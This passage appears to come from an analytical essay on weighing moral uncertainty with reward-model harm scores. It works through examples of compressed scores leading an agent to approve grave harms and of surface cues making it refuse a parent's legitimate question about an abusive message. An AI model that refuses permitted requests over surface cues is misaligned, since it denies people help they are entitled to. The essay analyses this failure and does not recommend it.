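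The other main argument is that moral uncertainty should be treated like any other uncertainty. A bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7 is worth about 10 cents to someone who hasn't calculated it, even though the answer is already fixed. MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat moral truths differently. Some philosophers disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2024) describes their view that what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever they believe, which leaves no role for weighing principles by their probability.

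### What the numbers have to mean

The sum makes sense only if differences in choiceworthiness are meaningful within each theory and comparable across theories. Adding a constant to all of one theory's numbers does not change how the options rank, because every option's total rises by the same amount. The arbitrary constant a reward model adds for each prompt therefore cancels out when the options are responses to the same prompt. Multiplying one theory's numbers by ten can change the ranking, because it gives that theory ten times as much influence.

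An example in *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that the unit in which a theory's scores are expressed can change the decision. A robot must choose between two rooms. A utilitarian theory scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, while a theory of duties scores them 0 and 3. With credences that the method adjusts to the context, the left room totals 0.2 and the right room 1.2, so the robot chooses the right room. If the duty score were 0.3 instead of 3, the right room would total only 0.12 and the robot would choose the left.

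In some moral theories, preferences between gambles show how much better one option is than another. A utilitarian who is indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 50% chance of saving two must think that saving the second person adds as much value as saving the first. Theories of duties often have no comparable way to measure differences. MacAskill and colleagues argue that on Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which of the two gaps is larger.

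To be weighed in a sum with other moral considerations, a theory of duties has to supply degrees of wrongness. A reward model's score could stand in for those degrees, but it would come from raters' choices, not the theory. Even a perfectly calibrated score would represent how bad those raters think a harm is, which a Kantian could reasonably consider irrelevant.

### The grave harm that gets approved

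In a hypothetical example, an agent has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which answering a request is worth +4. It has a credence of 0.4 in a theory of duties, on which answering is worth −2 if it would cause mild harm and −200 if it would cause grave harm. Refusing is worth 0 on both theories.

- Mild harm: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−2) = +1.6
- Grave harm: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−200) = −77.6

The agent should answer the first request and refuse the second. Suppose it instead relies on a reward model to score the two harms, and the model gives them −3 and −4 because pairwise training compresses differences that raters agree about.

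- Mild harm: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−3) = +1.2
- Grave harm: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−4) = +0.8

The agent now approves both harms. The scores pass the detection and ordering tests, since both harms score below the refusal and the grave one scores lower, but they fail proportionality. A credence of about 2% in the theory of duties would be enough to block the grave harm with the true wrongs, but it would take more than 50% with the compressed scores.

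Multiplying the scores by 1.75 turns them into −5.25 and −7, which corrects both decisions but leaves the scores in the wrong proportion. Suppose a third request would do the same grave harm, and answering it is worth +10 on the first theory. The total is then +3.2, and the agent approves it. Preventing this would take a factor above 3.75, and the agent would then wrongly refuse the original request with the mild harm. Multiplying by a constant would work for scores of −0.03 and −3, because their proportions are right and only their unit is wrong.

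Surface cues cause the opposite mistake. Say a parent asks what an abusive message to their child means, and the answer has to repeat a swear word to explain it. Answering is worth +1 on the first theory and does no wrong on the second, so the total should be +0.6. If the swear word takes two points off the score, the total is −0.2 and the agent refuses. (The two points are invented.)

Not every use of the scores is this demanding.

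| Use | Test the scores must pass | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking responses below a threshold | Detection, with one threshold for all prompts | Courteous poisoning instructions get through |
| Picking the less harmful of two responses | Ordering | A lethal recipe beats an insult |
| Weighing harm against benefit | Proportionality | The grave harm above totals +0.8 |
| Calculating expected harm | Proportionality | A small risk of disaster looks trivial |

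All four also need invariance, because rewording can move a score across a threshold or past another score. The last row applies whenever an agent is unsure what a response will cause. With the true wrongs, a 1% chance of the grave harm (0.01 × 200 = 2) is twice as bad as a 50% chance of the mild one (0.5 × 2 = 1). With the compressed scores, the grave risk comes to 0.04 and the mild risk to 1.5, so the mild risk looks nearly 40 times worse.

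Compression does have an advantage, though, because it limits how much an improbable theory can affect a decision. If wrongs can be arbitrarily large, a one-in-a-million credence in a theory that puts some act at −10 million contributes −10 to the total, which is enough to settle most everyday choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem fanaticism, and one proposed remedy is to limit how much anything can count. Such a limit has problems too, such as making a third life count for less because two have already been saved. A philosopher would also set the limit at astronomical stakes, while reward scores can level off wherever raters agree, which may be somewhere between an insult and a single death.

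### Safety as a constraint

Many people would object that the example shouldn't weigh the grave harm against helpfulness at all. If safety is a constraint, an agent first rules out every response that violates it and then picks the most helpful of the rest. The scores are then needed only to identify which responses violate the constraint.

Under the safe-completion reward that Yuan and colleagues describe, a severe violation gets no reward however helpful it is, so it doesn't matter if the grader can't tell a severe violation from a catastrophic one. Proportionality still matters in Safe RLHF, which limits only the average cost of responses, so the grader has to assign a catastrophe a much higher cost than an insult.

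Constraints are also hard to apply when it is uncertain whether an act will break one. Driving a friend to the airport carries some risk of killing a pedestrian, so a ban on all such risks would forbid nearly everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers limiting the probability instead, but such a limit looks arbitrary, and risks that each fall below it can exceed it together. Suppose two skiers are each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a sniper may shoot deliberate attackers but never an innocent person. If the acceptable risk is 10% and each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent, the sniper may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 15.4%, so killing both with a single bullet is forbidden.

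A chatbot would have this problem on a much larger scale. If the limit were 0.1% per answer and every answer carried a 0.05% risk of grave harm, all of them would pass, and a million answers would lead to about 500 grave harms.

Giving the constraint absolute priority would avoid this, but the agent would then have to minimize the probability of a violation above all else, which for a chatbot means refusing almost everything. A more workable version uses finite numbers. Saving lives might be worth at most 100 in total, and killing an innocent person −1,000. Killing someone for certain is then never permissible, but taking up to a 10% risk of killing someone can be permissible if enough lives are at stake. A stricter constraint gets a larger penalty, so this version again treats severity as a quantity.

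The constraint reply therefore holds for clear and severe violations, where all that matters is whether a response violates the constraint. It holds for risky cases only if something other than the score measures severity. It also assumes that the scores pass the detection test, and scores from a model that follows surface cues may fail it. In the reservoir example, any threshold that made the cue-following model block the poisoning instructions would also block every other response except the refusal.

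### Training that discards the scale

Training often discards the scale of the scores, so compression may sometimes make no difference. DeepSeek-R1's formula, for example, divides out the scale within each group of responses to the same prompt. If one group contains a refusal scored 0 and a mild harm scored −2, and another contains a refusal scored 0 and a grave harm scored −200, the refusal becomes +1 and the harm becomes −1 in both groups. Even if the original scores were perfect, the formula removes the information about which prompt led to the worse harm, so compressing them would lose nothing further.

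This is not true when harms of different severity are in the same group, because their scores keep their relative spacing. The table uses the wrongs and scores from the example above.

| Response | True wrong | Advantage | Compressed score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | +0.72 | 0 | +1.37 |
| Mild harm | −2 | +0.70 | −3 | −0.39 |
| Grave harm | −200 | −1.41 | −4 | −0.98 |

Scores proportional to the true wrongs discourage the grave harm more strongly, but they also raise the probability of the mild harm, almost as much as they raise that of the refusal, because the grave harm lowers the average score so much. Proportional scores therefore aren't automatically better for training, and a developer who wanted to get rid of both harms might prefer the compressed scores.

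Other methods keep the scale of the rewards. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyzes updates that depend on the reward minus the policy's average, without the division. The two-response groups would then give ±1 and ±100 (if the policy's average equals the group's), and compression would matter a good deal.

Normalizing within each decision doesn't work for moral weighing either. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a similar method, treating the distance between the best and worst available options as equal for every theory in every choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this method trades the same two theories off differently from one choice to the next, and can produce a series of choices that every theory involved ranks below an available alternative. It also removes differences in stakes between dilemmas, so an agent using it can't take more care over the serious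 ones.

### Errors that don't hurt training

A reward model can also be wrong without doing damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* studies training methods that tend to make a response more likely if its reward is above the policy's average and less likely if it is below. An incorrect reward is usually benign if it is still below the average. For example, if the average is −1, scoring a gravely harmful response at −4 instead of −200 is usually benign because training still makes the response less likely.

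Some scoring errors help the policy learn. In one simulation, the best response earned 1, a mediocre one earned 0.8 and the rest earned −1. When the best response was rare at the start, the policy got stuck on the mediocre one. Wrongly scoring the mediocre response at −1 led the policy directly to the best one.

By this account, surface cues are more dangerous in training than compression, which is probably tolerable. The harmful errors are those that give a bad response a high or even middling reward. The cue follower made this error when it scored the poisoning instructions above the group's average.

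The proofs assume a much simpler policy than a language model, a single prompt and exact updates. The paper also counts errors as benign if they concern responses that the policy almost never produces. The proof shows that the trained policy's probabilities will be close to those it would have had with correct rewards. This is less reassuring for grave harms, because even a tiny difference in their probability can be morally important. A grave harm worth −200 that occurs once in 10,000 responses does as much wrong on average as a mild harm worth −2 that occurs once in a hundred.

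None of this helps an agent that makes decisions directly from the scores. An error is harmless in that case only if the agent still picks the same option.

### Voting instead of comparing

Since a common scale is so hard to find, some researchers try to do without one. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule, a voting method in which each theory gives an option one point for every option it ranks lower, multiplied by the credence in that theory. Their example is a judge who believes a murder suspect is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She can convict, call a retrial or acquit, and she has credence in three theories:

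- 35% in one that ranks them convict, retrial, acquit
- 34% in one that ranks them retrial, acquit, convict
- 31% in one that ranks them acquit, retrial, convict

The retrial scores highest, with 1.34 points against 0.96 for acquitting and 0.70 for convicting, even though convicting ranks first under the most credible theory.

A reward model would only need to pass the ordering test to be used in such a vote. But when the only options are to answer or refuse, severity doesn't affect the vote. In the earlier example, answering gets 0.6 points and refusing gets 0.4 whether the harm is mild or grave, so the agent approves the grave harm even if the scores aren't compressed.

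*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) tested two other voting methods on simulated agents. The agents faced versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else. A utilitarian theory counted all harms, while a deontological theory counted only those the agent caused.

In Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget to spend on credence-weighted votes for or against actions. A separate learner for each theory is trained to cast the votes that get the best result by that theory's standards. In the basic trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track, because both learners spent their whole budget every time. Stakes began to matter only when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row with one budget, so that saving votes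 could help. The method also almost never chose a compromise that was second best under both theories, and training was often unstable.

Variance voting prevents this tactical spending by calculating the votes directly:

vote of theory i for action a = (Q_i(a) − μ_i) / σ_i

Q_i(a) is the expected total choiceworthiness of the action under theory i, μ_i is the average over the available actions, and σ_i is the typical spread between actions across the situations the agent meets. This method responded to stakes and found compromises, but it was distorted when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button that neither theory would ever recommend pressing. The button was worth −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one, so it inflated the utilitarian spread far more than the deontological spread and weakened the utilitarian theory's vote on everything else.

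In a simplified case with a single decision, adding a button that nobody would press changes what the agent does. Five people are on the main track and one is on the side track, and the agent has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism. Without the button, the weighted votes are 1.2 for diverting the trolley and 0.8 against, so the agent diverts it. With the button, they are 0.017 for and 0.089 against, so the agent lets the five people die. Some problem of this kind is unavoidable. By Arrow's theorem, a voting method that doesn't use chance can ignore irrelevant options and respect unanimous preferences only if a single theory dictates every result.

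Variance voting would correct scores that are in the wrong unit, but it can't undo compression, because it takes the proportions within each theory as given. Suppose the agent from the earlier example gets nine requests that would do the mild harm for every one that would do the grave harm. The first theory's weighted vote for answering is always 1.2. With the true wrongs, the theory of duties' vote against answering the grave request is 2.53, so the agent refuses. With the compressed scores, that vote is only 1.03, so the agent answers.

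Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest that a common scale may be hard but not impossible to find. Researchers could ask experts for choiceworthiness values directly, or ask them what an uncertain agent should do in many situations and infer the scale from their answers. For harmlessness scores, the second approach could mean asking how large a benefit is needed to justify each harm, which a preference between two responses doesn't show.
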